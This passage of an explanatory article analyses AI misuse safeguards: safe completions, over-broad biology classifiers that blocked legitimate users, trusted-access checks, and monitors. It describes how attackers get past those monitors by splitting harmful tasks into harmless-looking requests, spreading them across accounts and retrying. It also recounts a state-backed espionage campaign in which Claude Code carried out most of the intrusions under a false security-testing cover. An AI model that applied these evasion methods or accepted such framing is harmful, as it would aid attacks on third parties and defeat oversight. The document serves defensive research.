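OpenAI also tested 620 prompts related to biological risk. The controlled models were equally safe, and safe completions raised helpfulness by about half a point. GPT-5 Thinking tended to give unsafe answers less often than o3, and the automated grader rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

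One exception was malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, where the controlled model with safe completions was slightly less safe than the one with refusal training. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. That would fit a reward that sometimes scores a helpful answer with a small violation higher than a fully safe one.

These figures don't isolate the effect of framing, because the benign, dual-use and malicious groups contain different requests. The prompts also come from ordinary traffic, so they don't test how the models respond to people who adapt their framing after each refusal. The closest evidence is the pair of pyrotechnics questions. o3 answered one version in full, while GPT-5 withheld the operational detail from its answer to that version and offered general safety guidance instead. OpenAI wanted this behaviour, but it is only one example.

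Developers can also make refusals more useful without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by steering the model's response towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This might suit services that want to keep a strict rule but give honest users more than a flat refusal.

A classifier in front of the model can cancel the benefit of safe completions if it blocks an entire subject, because it also blocks requests that the model could have answered safely in general terms.

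### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and that it planned to reduce false positives later. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the general release by weeks or months.

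Anthropic says it blocked so much partly because sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Legitimate research can also closely resemble dangerous work. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Blocking a whole subject makes framing much less useful to an attacker, because the stated purpose doesn't matter if the classifier recognises the subject. But nearly everyone this blocks is harmless. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

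The update, announced on August 7, made Fable 5 more useful for everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means or what might cause a symptom. Students can get more help with biology, and healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. The classifier also keeps a safety margin, like the one on Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers.

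In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the new rules classify safe requests correctly, most of the old fallbacks were unnecessary. But the announcement doesn't give the number of fallbacks before or after the update. The share of biology queries that trigger a fallback could have dropped from 20% to about 3%, or from 2% to about 0.3%.

Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones, and that the boundary moved to allow more requests. It says the classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and dual-use research. Anthropic published neither the text of the new rules nor the classifier's detection rate. Without detection rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from allowing more requests.

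Changing the rules on what is permitted can reduce reported false positives even if the classifier is no more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives and attributes part of it to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the old rules did not permit.

Strict safeguards can also drive away a developer's customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Axios repeated the 85% figure when it covered the release of Fable 5.1 in September, but the figure probably refers to the August improvement, not a further cut of the same size.

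Average scores can understate how much safeguards still hinder some researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares two versions of one model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Fable 5.2, which has safeguards for general use, scored 74.6%, and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-percentage-point difference matters little to most scientists, but the safeguards could block most of a virologist's work.

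### Verifying the person

Specialists who need dangerous details can't get them from a service that withholds them from everyone. Trusted-access programmes let these specialists prove who they are, so the service doesn't have to rely on the purpose they state in a prompt.

A check makes a false claim harder to sustain, so the claim regains some value as evidence. In the earlier example, attackers made up 3.3% of the people who claimed to be researchers. Suppose all the claimants apply for access, and the check approves 90% of honest applicants but only 5% of attackers. Attackers would then make up about 0.2% of the people with access. The real figures would depend on how good the checks are and how much effort attackers put into passing them.

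OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes one of these checks. Applicants have to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and their research has to fit the organisation's mission. Approved organisations may use the models only for the work in their application, which can include vaccine development, genomics and public health. OpenAI can ask for more evidence at any time and can suspend access.

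In *Life science research special access program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, although some blocks remain. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program similarly offers professionals models with more permissive biology safeguards. Both companies still restrict what verified users can do, and those restrictions would also apply to an attacker who passes the check.

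These programmes favour people backed by an institution. An independent researcher may have a good reason for asking a question but no organisation to confirm it, and a novelist wouldn't qualify for a biology programme. Services still need good content rules for everyone outside the programmes.

Verifying credentials through a trusted-access check also can't rule out harmful intent. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* reports that Anthropic said it had flagged and stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans* is more cautious, describing examples in which Anthropic's systems could have contributed to weapons development and noting that the claim met some scepticism. It is unclear whether those scientists would have passed a trusted-access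 check.

OpenAI's terms address this risk by making the customer responsible for monitoring its own staff. Each organisation must have controls such as regular access reviews, name someone to oversee use of the programme, and report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. Anthropic does some of the monitoring itself and by default keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days for that purpose.

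## Watching whole conversations and accounts

Most users never go through an identity check, so a service also has to watch for people who split a harmful task into separate requests. This is easiest within one conversation, where the service already has all the requests in order.

### Judging the conversation again at every turn

A sequential monitor is a stateful monitor that judges all the requests in a conversation each time a new one arrives. It works as follows:

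1. The service adds the new request to the earlier ones.
2. The monitor, usually a small language model with written instructions, scores how likely it is that the requests together serve a harmful goal.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the guarded model answers.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the service withholds the answer and stops the conversation or sends it for a closer check.

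Write q₁, q₂, … for the requests. A stateless classifier computes a score from q_t alone, whereas a sequential monitor computes

s_t = f(q₁, q₂, …, q_t)

and stops the conversation at the first turn t where s_t ≥ τ. These invented scores show the difference for a task split into five pieces:

| Request | Score when judged alone | Score when judged with all earlier requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
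| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the sequential monitor stops the conversation at the fourth request. A stateless classifier would need a threshold of 0.2 or lower to stop any of the requests, and would then block many honest users.

The monitor processes the whole conversation again at every turn. For n requests of equal length, it processes n(n + 1)/2 request-lengths of text instead of n, which is 28 instead of 7 for seven requests and 1,275 instead of 50 for fifty. A service can avoid most of the repeated work by storing the results of earlier passes, as Anthropic does for its exchange classifier.

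Each turn is another chance for a false alarm, like each chunk of a long input, so a developer should measure the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags at least once.

### The DecomposedHarm study

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* introduces DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for testing such monitors. The tasks cover question answering, image generation and work by agents, and each has a version split into harmless-looking subtasks. The split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o.

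The study's best lightweight monitor was an inexpensive model with carefully written instructions. Its defence success rate was 93%, higher than those of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. It also cut costs by 90% and latency by 50%, which matters for a monitor that has to run before every answer.

An attacker could try to distract a sequential monitor with unrelated requests. The researchers tested this by mixing many random tasks into the split ones, and also used automated red-teaming against the monitors. They report that the monitors remained robust and call this kind of defence "surprisingly easy".

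That conclusion applies to attackers who keep every piece in one conversation. A defence success rate also needs a false-positive rate beside it.

### An independent test with false positives

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on DecomposedHarm's agent tasks at a fixed false-positive rate. They used 582 harmful tasks, with a median of seven requests, and 583 harmless ones. The open-weight model Gemma 4 played the agent and simulated the results of its actions. They also made a second version of each harmful task, with a 50% chance of inserting a harmless request between each harmful request and the next.

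One of their measures is AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC covers every threshold, including many that no service would use, so a high value doesn't guarantee good detection at a low false-positive rate.

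The team also measured when each monitor first raised a flag. For every task, they defined a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the final goal. These are the results with Gemma 4 as the judge. In the last two columns, each monitor can flag up to 10% of harmless tasks.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
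| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The combined intent of everything so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given everything so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that a first model extracts and a second one scores | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Access to the whole conversation cut the share of missed tasks from 22% to between 4% and 7%. This supports the claim that sequential monitors work well within a conversation.

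The timing results look much worse, mostly because the monitors flagged tasks before the window opened. An early flag is enough to stop an attack, but it is harder to justify to the user because it often came at a preparatory step that caused no harm itself. The monitor of combined intent also lost credit because it often flagged the user's request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. When Pramod and colleagues adjusted for this, it did about as well as the monitor of actions.

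The choice between judging intent and judging actions matters more when the user isn't the attacker. In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email. The monitor that judged combined intent had an AUC of only 0.52 on these attacks, compared with 0.985 for the monitor that judged actions. The harmless examples contained the same malicious instruction, but the agent ignored it, so only the agent's behaviour distinguished them from the harmful ones. For an operator who needs one monitor for both threats, judging actions is the better choice, because it lowered AUC on split tasks by less than 0.01.

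These figures probably overstate how well the monitors would work in practice. Gemma was told the harmful goal when it played the agent, so it sometimes acted on the goal earlier than the requests required. That may explain why even a monitor that judged one message at a time caught 78% of the tasks. A false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for automatic blocking, since a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 100,000 of them.

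### Pieces that look harmless to people too

DecompBench, the set of agent tasks in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, is a harder test because each task is designed to be split. It has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six.

Three recent safety classifiers, Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, each labelled about 97% of the 1,522 subtasks harmless when given each subtask without the task it came from. A person who checked a sample of 150 agreed with 95% to 99% of the labels, so the classifiers were mostly right about the text they were given.

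If a classifier flags 3% of subtasks and its flags are independent, the share of six-part tasks with at least one flagged piece is

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

So a monitor that only counted flags would have nothing to count in about five of every six tasks. A better design keeps each piece's score, because several scores just below the threshold may be informative together.

Newer agents refuse the pieces somewhat more often. The three smallest agents in the study refused at least one piece in 2% to 6% of split tasks, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 5 and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two still completed 43% and 48% of the split tasks, respectively, although each had refused more than 93% of the same tasks when given them whole.

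The testers cleared the conversation history after every subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one. The agent's work carried over only through the files and records it had changed. A sequential monitor that restarts with each conversation would have had access to only one subtask at a time.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, measured how much it helps attackers to spread a split attack over separate conversations and accounts. At modest false-positive rates, a monitor that reads one conversation at a time caught essentially all the split attacks that stayed in one conversation, but only about 20% of those that were spread out.

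### Three ways to judge an account

The service can still connect conversations when they all belong to one account. Brown and colleagues used their benchmark of refused biology and cybersecurity questions both to measure misuse uplift and to compare ways of detecting the attacker.

#### Single prompts

The simplest method scores each prompt on its own and flags the user if any score is too high. The researchers tested Llama Guard 3, an earlier Meta classifier, on pieces of the benchmark's harmful questions mixed with pieces of questions that models readily answer. The classifier had an AUC of 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks.

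They then trained the classifier on a fifth of the data from each kind of attack. Its AUC rose to 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on the jailbreaks. This favoured the defender, who would rarely have examples of an attacker's exact method. Even so, a randomly chosen harmful piece would score below a randomly chosen harmless one about a quarter of the time.

#### A rolling window

A rolling window gives the monitor the user's most recent prompts from all conversations. Its size depends on how much text the monitor can read, and Brown and colleagues assume it holds about 30 prompts. This works when a large share of the user's prompts are harmful, but an attacker who sends enough harmless ones in between can push the earlier pieces of a split request out of the window.

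If each prompt independently has a probability h of being harmful, a window of 30 prompts contains 30h harmful ones on average. The monitor can detect a connection between harmful prompts only if the window contains at least two.

| Harmful share of the user's prompts | Average number in a window of 30 | Chance that the window contains at least two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 15 | almost 100% |
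| 1 in 10 | 3 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.3 | 4% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.075 | 0.3% |

The monitor checks a new window with every prompt, so it has more than one chance to catch the attack. An attacker can remove those chances by spacing the pieces evenly.

#### A buffer of the most suspicious prompts

A buffer keeps each user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are. Brown and colleagues' version stores the 30 that the trained classifier scored highest. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the stored ones, ordered from most to least suspicious, and judges whether the user is harmful. If so, the service denies the user's later requests.

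The researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier prompts. They tried two models as the judge and measured each one's AUC on single prompts and on buffers:

| Judge | Single prompts | Buffer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), trained on the attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse than the smaller classifier at judging single prompts but gained much more from the buffer. Finding a common purpose in 30 prompts takes reasoning that the smaller classifier didn't learn from training on separate prompts. A service can use a stronger judge here because reading a buffer takes only one extra call to the model.

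A buffer still depends on the single-prompt scores that fill it. Suppose a user has sent q prompts, nearly all harmless, and the buffer holds m of them. A harmful prompt gets in only if its score is in roughly the top m/q of the history. For a buffer of 30 and a history of 400, that means the top 7.5%, and for a history of 4,000, the top 0.75%. The expected number of harmful prompts in the buffer is therefore about

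number of harmful prompts × the classifier's recall at a false-positive rate of m/q

Harmless traffic makes q larger and so lowers that recall. In the study, mixing in harmless prompts degraded every classifier, but it hurt the buffer less. The appendix reports what share of flags were correct when thresholds were set to catch 90% of the harmful cases. When one prompt in 100 was harmful, 13% of the buffer's flags were correct, compared with 1.5% of the single-prompt flags. When one in 4,000 was harmful, the shares were 17% for the buffer and below 0.1% for single prompts.

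The two sets of figures may not be directly comparable, since one method flags prompts and the other flags users. But more than 80% of the buffer's flags were wrong at every level of dilution. These error figures equal one minus the share of correct flags in every row, so they measure the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless users who were flagged, although the appendix labels them false-positive rates.

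Real accounts may be easier to judge in one respect, because everyday prompts such as recipe requests would rarely enter the buffer. The harmless prompts in the test seem to have been pieces of WMDP questions, which resemble the harmful prompts much more closely.

Buffers are also more likely to flag honest users who send many prompts, unless the developer corrects for it. The 30 most suspicious prompts out of 10,000 will usually look worse than the 30 most suspicious out of 100, even if both users are honest. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had a related problem with their own monitor, where ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and raised the false-positive rate. Developers can set separate thresholds for accounts with short and long histories, or give old prompts less weight. Reducing the weight of old prompts also helps a patient attacker, so the rate of reduction has to match how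 long a dangerous task takes.

### Most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even a much better monitor would flag mostly honest users if attackers were rare enough. Suppose 100 of a service's million accounts are malicious. A monitor that detects 90% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag 90 malicious accounts and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts will be malicious.

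In general, if a share π of accounts are malicious and the monitor has recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The table keeps recall at 90% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Malicious share of flagged accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
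| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Precision reaches about 50% when the false-positive rate equals recall times the malicious share, which is 0.009% here. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 15% to 17%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) describes the base-rate fallacy as judging a detector by its nominal performance when the events it looks for are rare. The benchmark assumes that about 8% of queries to deployed models are malicious. *StepShield* (2026), which tests detectors of rogue agents, calculates that if 8.1% of cases were bad, a detector with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate would be right in 60% of its alerts. If only 1 in 10,000 cases were bad, about 0.2% of the same detector's alerts would be right.

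Neither base rate is correct for every service. A rate of 8% might be right if misuse is defined broadly enough to include rude or mildly prohibited requests, but people trying to build weapons are presumably far rarer. A developer should therefore estimate the base rate for the specific harm the monitor targets, and calculate precision for a range of base rates.

How often a service reviews accounts also affects how many honest users it flags. If it reviews them monthly with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and errors are independent from month to month, it will flag about 0.6% of honest users over a year, or 6,000 in a million. In practice the total will be lower, because the errors will tend to fall on the same people each month.

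Summary scores can hide how many people a monitor flags. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting employees who misuse their access, two language models both scored 0.80 on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. One model escalated three people for investigation and the other 41. An evaluation of an account monitor should always report how many innocent people it would flag.

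A second check can make a modest monitor useful. Continuing the example, a false-positive rate of 0.05% leaves 590 flagged accounts. If investigators confirm 95% of the malicious accounts and 2% of the honest ones, they would confirm about 86 malicious accounts and 10 honest ones, raising precision from 15% to about 90%. The investigators need evidence that the monitor didn't already use, or they may repeat its mistakes.

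### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a real example of that further evidence. In the report, published on November 13, Anthropic said it had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a law firm's summary of the report, the group posed as a cybersecurity company doing defensive tests, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation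 independently.

The campaign used a false professional framing, and software outside Claude divided the operation into small technical jobs, each of which a real security tester might request. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

A longer record can contradict a cover story that fits each request on its own. Security companies do test their clients' systems, but it would be unusual for one to test 30 major companies and government agencies in unrelated sectors at the same time. An account's activity can reveal the number of targets, the pace of the work and the reuse of results across sessions, which may not appear in any single request.

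Some of the intrusions succeeded, so Anthropic's monitoring was too slow to protect every target. The relevant delay runs from the group's first malicious request, so the detection date alone doesn't show how slow the monitoring was. Anthropic told the public two months after detection. For live defence, a developer should record how much of the harmful task an attacker completes before the first flag and before the ban, because a monitor could eventually find every campaign but only after most of the damage was done.

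After the discovery, Anthropic banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* adds that the company shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners, updated its detection systems, added new classifiers and began developing tools for earlier detection. Warning the victims may have been the most valuable step, because it let them remove the intruder from their systems, which banning the accounts couldn't do.

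The case is good evidence that investigators can connect split requests in practice, but weaker evidence for any particular monitor. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic didn't specify how the group split its activity among accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether a buffer on each account would have been enough. Anthropic's reports also can't include campaigns it never discovered.

Anthropic has since investigated many more groups. Malpedia is a catalogue of malware and the groups behind it. Its entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) also lists a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, tagged with 37 of Anthropic's labels for threat groups.

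### Privacy

Account monitoring requires a service to keep and reread what people have written. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn against treating high AUC scores as proof that monitors are ready to control real users' access.

A buffer stores much less than a full history, which helps privacy. But it keeps the prompts that look most alarming, and for an honest user these may be questions about an overdose, an abusive partner or a criminal charge. A leak of the buffers could therefore do more harm than a leak of the same number of random prompts. Restricting the monitor to one area, such as biological weapons, would keep most of these prompts out, since the classifier that fills the buffer would usually give them low scores.

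How long a service should keep data depends on the threat. If it deleted everything after 30 days, a monitor could not compare the first and last pieces of a three-month biological weapons project. The service could keep scores and short topic labels for longer than the text. That would reveal less about users than keeping the full text, but it would also give investigators less evidence to clear an innocent user.

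Human review has a similar trade-off, because it prevents some wrongful bans but requires letting employees read private conversations. Reviewers would read less if they saw the buffer first and the surrounding conversations only when the buffer left real doubt. But they should have to read the surrounding conversations before confirming a ban, because the innocent explanation is often there.

### The cost of wrongful bans

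Someone who loses an account may lose their work, their saved conversations and a tool their job depends on. To decide whether to ban every flagged account, a developer can compare that cost with the harm a ban prevents. Let B be the average cost of banning an honest user, H the average harm prevented by banning a malicious one, and p the share of flagged accounts that are malicious. Banning them all does more good than harm only if

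H / B > (1 − p) / p

For a ban to be justified at a precision of 15%, the harm prevented by a correct ban has to be more than about 5.6 times the harm done by a wrongful one, and at 0.9% it has to be about 111 times. The harm from a possible mass-casualty attack could easily exceed either threshold, so the comparison can seem to justify banning almost anyone.

Two things weaken that argument. First, H is only the harm that the ban itself prevents. A determined attacker may open another account the same day, so the ban may prevent little harm, while an honest user who obeys it loses all access to the service. Second, a ban is rarely the only option. The service can route the account's requests to a weaker model, block one subject, ask for proof of identity or have someone investigate. If a temporary block on detailed virology answers prevents nearly as much harm as a ban, the developer should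 prefer it, because an honest user can still use the service for everything else.

The service can then match its response to the strength of the evidence. A high score from the monitor might justify a stricter threshold for the account's next few requests. A person should confirm the pattern before the service permanently removes an account. If waiting would let an attack continue, the service can suspend the account while someone checks. Suspension alerts the attacker, so investigators may sometimes prefer to restrict the dangerous answers quietly while they look for victims.

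Developers must also decide how to treat users whose harmful requests the model has already refused. Pramod and colleagues made versions of their harmful conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. The researchers count those flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. For an account monitor, a refused request is still some evidence about the user, but it is weak because people ask forbidden questions out of curiosity, to test the limits or because they didn't know the rule. One refusal shouldn't move an account far towards a ban.

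Accounts with many users need separate treatment. A company that builds a product on a model may send requests from thousands of customers through one account. Their harmless traffic can hide an attacker, and requests from unrelated people can combine into a suspicious pattern that nobody intended. Banning the account would also cut off every customer. The model's developer can ask such companies to attach a stable, anonymous identifier to each customer's requests. The monitor can then keep a separate buffer for each customer, and the service can block just the person responsible.

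Honest users need a way to appeal bans. Successful appeals also show the developer some of its mistakes, which the number of bans can't, since it measures only how often the monitor and its reviewers agreed to act. Many people will leave without appealing, so to estimate how many mistakes appeals miss, the developer can have reviewers who weren't involved in the original decisions recheck a random sample of banned accounts.

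## When the service cannot tell which accounts belong together

Account buffers and similar monitors work only if an attacker's requests reach the service under one identity. If the attacker spreads a task over accounts that the service can't connect, each buffer holds too little of the task to judge. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University worked out the best any monitor could do in this situation. They found that without evidence from outside the requests, a monitor can stop such attacks only by also denying many honest requests for the same things.

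### Linkable groups and access coalitions

Sun and colleagues distinguish linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from the same account. An access coalition is a party, such as one person or several people who share files, that can put all the answers it receives in one place.

Whether a harmful task succeeds depends on which answers a coalition collects, but the service can observe only linkable groups. For example, an attacker with five unconnected accounts is one coalition spread across five groups. A company that serves thousands of customers through one account is a single group containing many coalitions.

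### Two worlds that look identical

Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces, and three new accounts each request a different one. The accounts could belong to three strangers with unrelated projects, or to one attacker who combines the answers on their own computer. If the text, account details and timing are the same in both cases, a monitor must treat them the same way, so it either lets the attacker finish or denies at least one of the strangers.

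Analysing the requests more closely doesn't help, because exchange classifiers, activation probes and summaries all start from the same requests and so give the same results in both worlds. Sun and colleagues prove this for any signal that the service computes from the requests alone. To tell the worlds apart, the service needs something that differs between them, such as proof of identity or a record of what users did with the answers.

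The monitor can still stop the attack by blocking one of the pieces for everyone. The harm to honest users depends on how many of them want that piece.

### The limit with one attempt

To find the lowest possible cost, Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal defender with the full history of requests, perfect labels for the linkable groups and unlimited computing power. It can also know exactly which piece of which task each answer would provide. A real monitor with only the service's records can't do better.

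They assume that the attacker's request is interchangeable with honest requests for the same piece, so that each of those requests is equally likely to be the attacker's. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest attack success rate the defender can achieve is

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

The rate refers to whichever task the defender protects least well, and the two quantities are:

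- B: the number of honest requests for these pieces that the defender blocks, on average, during one attack
- D: the number of honest requests for the least requested piece of each harmful task, added up over all the tasks

Suppose the service has one task to protect, and honest users send 40, 25 and 5 requests for its three pieces. The attacker needs all three pieces, so the defender has to block only one, and blocking the third denies the fewest honest requests. Blocking every request for it stops the attack and denies 5 honest requests, so D is 5. A defender who can deny only one honest request on average can block the third piece in one attack out of five. The other four attacks succeed, so the attack success rate is 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

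A harmful task is therefore easiest to block without refusing many other users when it has a piece that hardly anyone else wants. Long tasks may be easier to block for this reason, since having more pieces makes it more likely that one is rare. A developer deciding where to be strict should look for that piece.

### The limit with retries

Honest users and attackers can both try again after a refusal. To stop someone who will make up to R attempts, the service has to block all R of them. Write β for the share of honest requests that it blocks, counting retries, and d for D as a share of all honest requests for the pieces. Sun and colleagues show that the lowest attack success rate is then

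attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β)))

With d = 0.1 and 1% of honest requests denied, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts allowed per piece (R) | Lowest attack success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 5 | 98% |
| 10 | 99% |

The rate rises from 90% to 98% because the service counts every refusal, so an honest user who is stopped five times uses up five times as much of the 1% allowance. A service could instead count people, or more exactly the share f of honest jobs that it blocks on every attempt. The limit is then max(0, 1 − f/d), which is 90% here however many attempts the service allows. Counting people may be fairer, since someone who receives five refusals has still lost only one answer.

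Retries are a more serious problem for a monitor whose verdict varies from one attempt to the next. If each attempt at a piece has an independent probability r of passing, the chance of getting all n pieces within R attempts each is

(1 − (1 − r)^R)^n

If an attacker needs four pieces and the monitor blocks 70% of attempts, the attacker gets all four 0.8% of the time with one attempt per piece, 48% with five and 89% with ten. The ideal defender prevents repeated attempts from helping by deciding once whether to block each piece and keeping to that decision. A real service can do the same only if it recognises reworded requests for the same piece.

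The attacker also learns from a refusal that the request failed, but the service doesn't learn whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, attackers who learned from the service's decisions had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for those who did not.

### The experiment

Sun and colleagues then tested monitors on programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose, which they ran only in an isolated computing environment. They screened 491 synthetic tasks. In 262 of them, the service refused the whole task, the attacker's own model failed at it, and the answers to its separate pieces worked when assembled. The main test used the 91 tasks for which the researchers had at least ten honest requests for every piece.

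Language models wrote those honest requests, which asked for the same software functions in harmless settings. A request counted as a match only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. This produced 11,393 matched requests for 365 pieces. The researchers also used 1.5 million ordinary requests from public collections.

An acceptable monitor could deny at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary traffic. The researchers repeatedly changed which matched requests belonged to the attacker without changing the text, so a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising the attacker's style.

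The researchers tested ten policies, including one with no defence. The table shows the results with one attempt per piece. The new families are groups of related tasks that the researchers kept out of training and threshold setting. The researchers gave the last policy information that no real monitor has, namely exactly which function each request would provide.

| Policy | Attack success, main test | Matched requests denied | Attack success, new families | Matched requests denied |
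| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian on the current request | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests from all accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model judging a summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Model comparing requests with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
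| Model judging a list of functions requested | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known functions | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact knowledge of functions, tracked across all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy either let nearly all the attacks through or denied too many matched requests. On the new families, when the number of honest requests for each piece was highest, every policy that stayed within both caps allowed at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them on the second.

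Some of the failures are weak evidence of how well a monitor could work. Several policies blocked nothing because the researchers had found no useful threshold within the caps on their calibration data. But poor thresholds don't explain the overall result. When the researchers chose thresholds using the new families, the lowest attack success rate was still 96% with 1% of matched requests denied and 60% with 10% denied. The four policies that used a language model as judge used a small one, with 2 billion parameters. A better judge would recognise more of the pieces, but even the policy with exact knowledge had to deny more than a fifth of matched requests.

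The researchers also gave that policy a separate record for each linkable group. The policy then denied no matched requests and stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new group for every piece. A hypothetical monitor with information about which answers the attacker would combine could stop every attack without denying any honest request. The real monitors lacked information about who was combining the answers.

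### Whose requests the caps protect

The 1% cap applies to honest requests for the same functions, which may be a tiny part of a service's traffic. They made up 0.061% of honest requests in one of the replays. At that share, the policy with exact knowledge would stop every first attempt while blocking about 0.016% of all honest requests, less than the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's January 2026 system flagged. Sun and colleagues warn that counting this way can understate the harm a defence does to honest users, because the people who need those functions would still lose about a quarter of their requests.

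A developer might accept that loss of access for honest users in a narrow and very dangerous field. Anthropic accepted a greater loss when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. A defence is therefore still possible under this limit, but without outside evidence it has to take access away from honest people who want the same answers. The developer has to decide whether the danger justifies that.

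### Are attack requests really interchangeable?

The result depends entirely on attackers' requests looking like honest ones, and the experiment was designed to make them interchangeable. We don't know whether they look alike in real traffic, because public datasets don't record who combined the answers.

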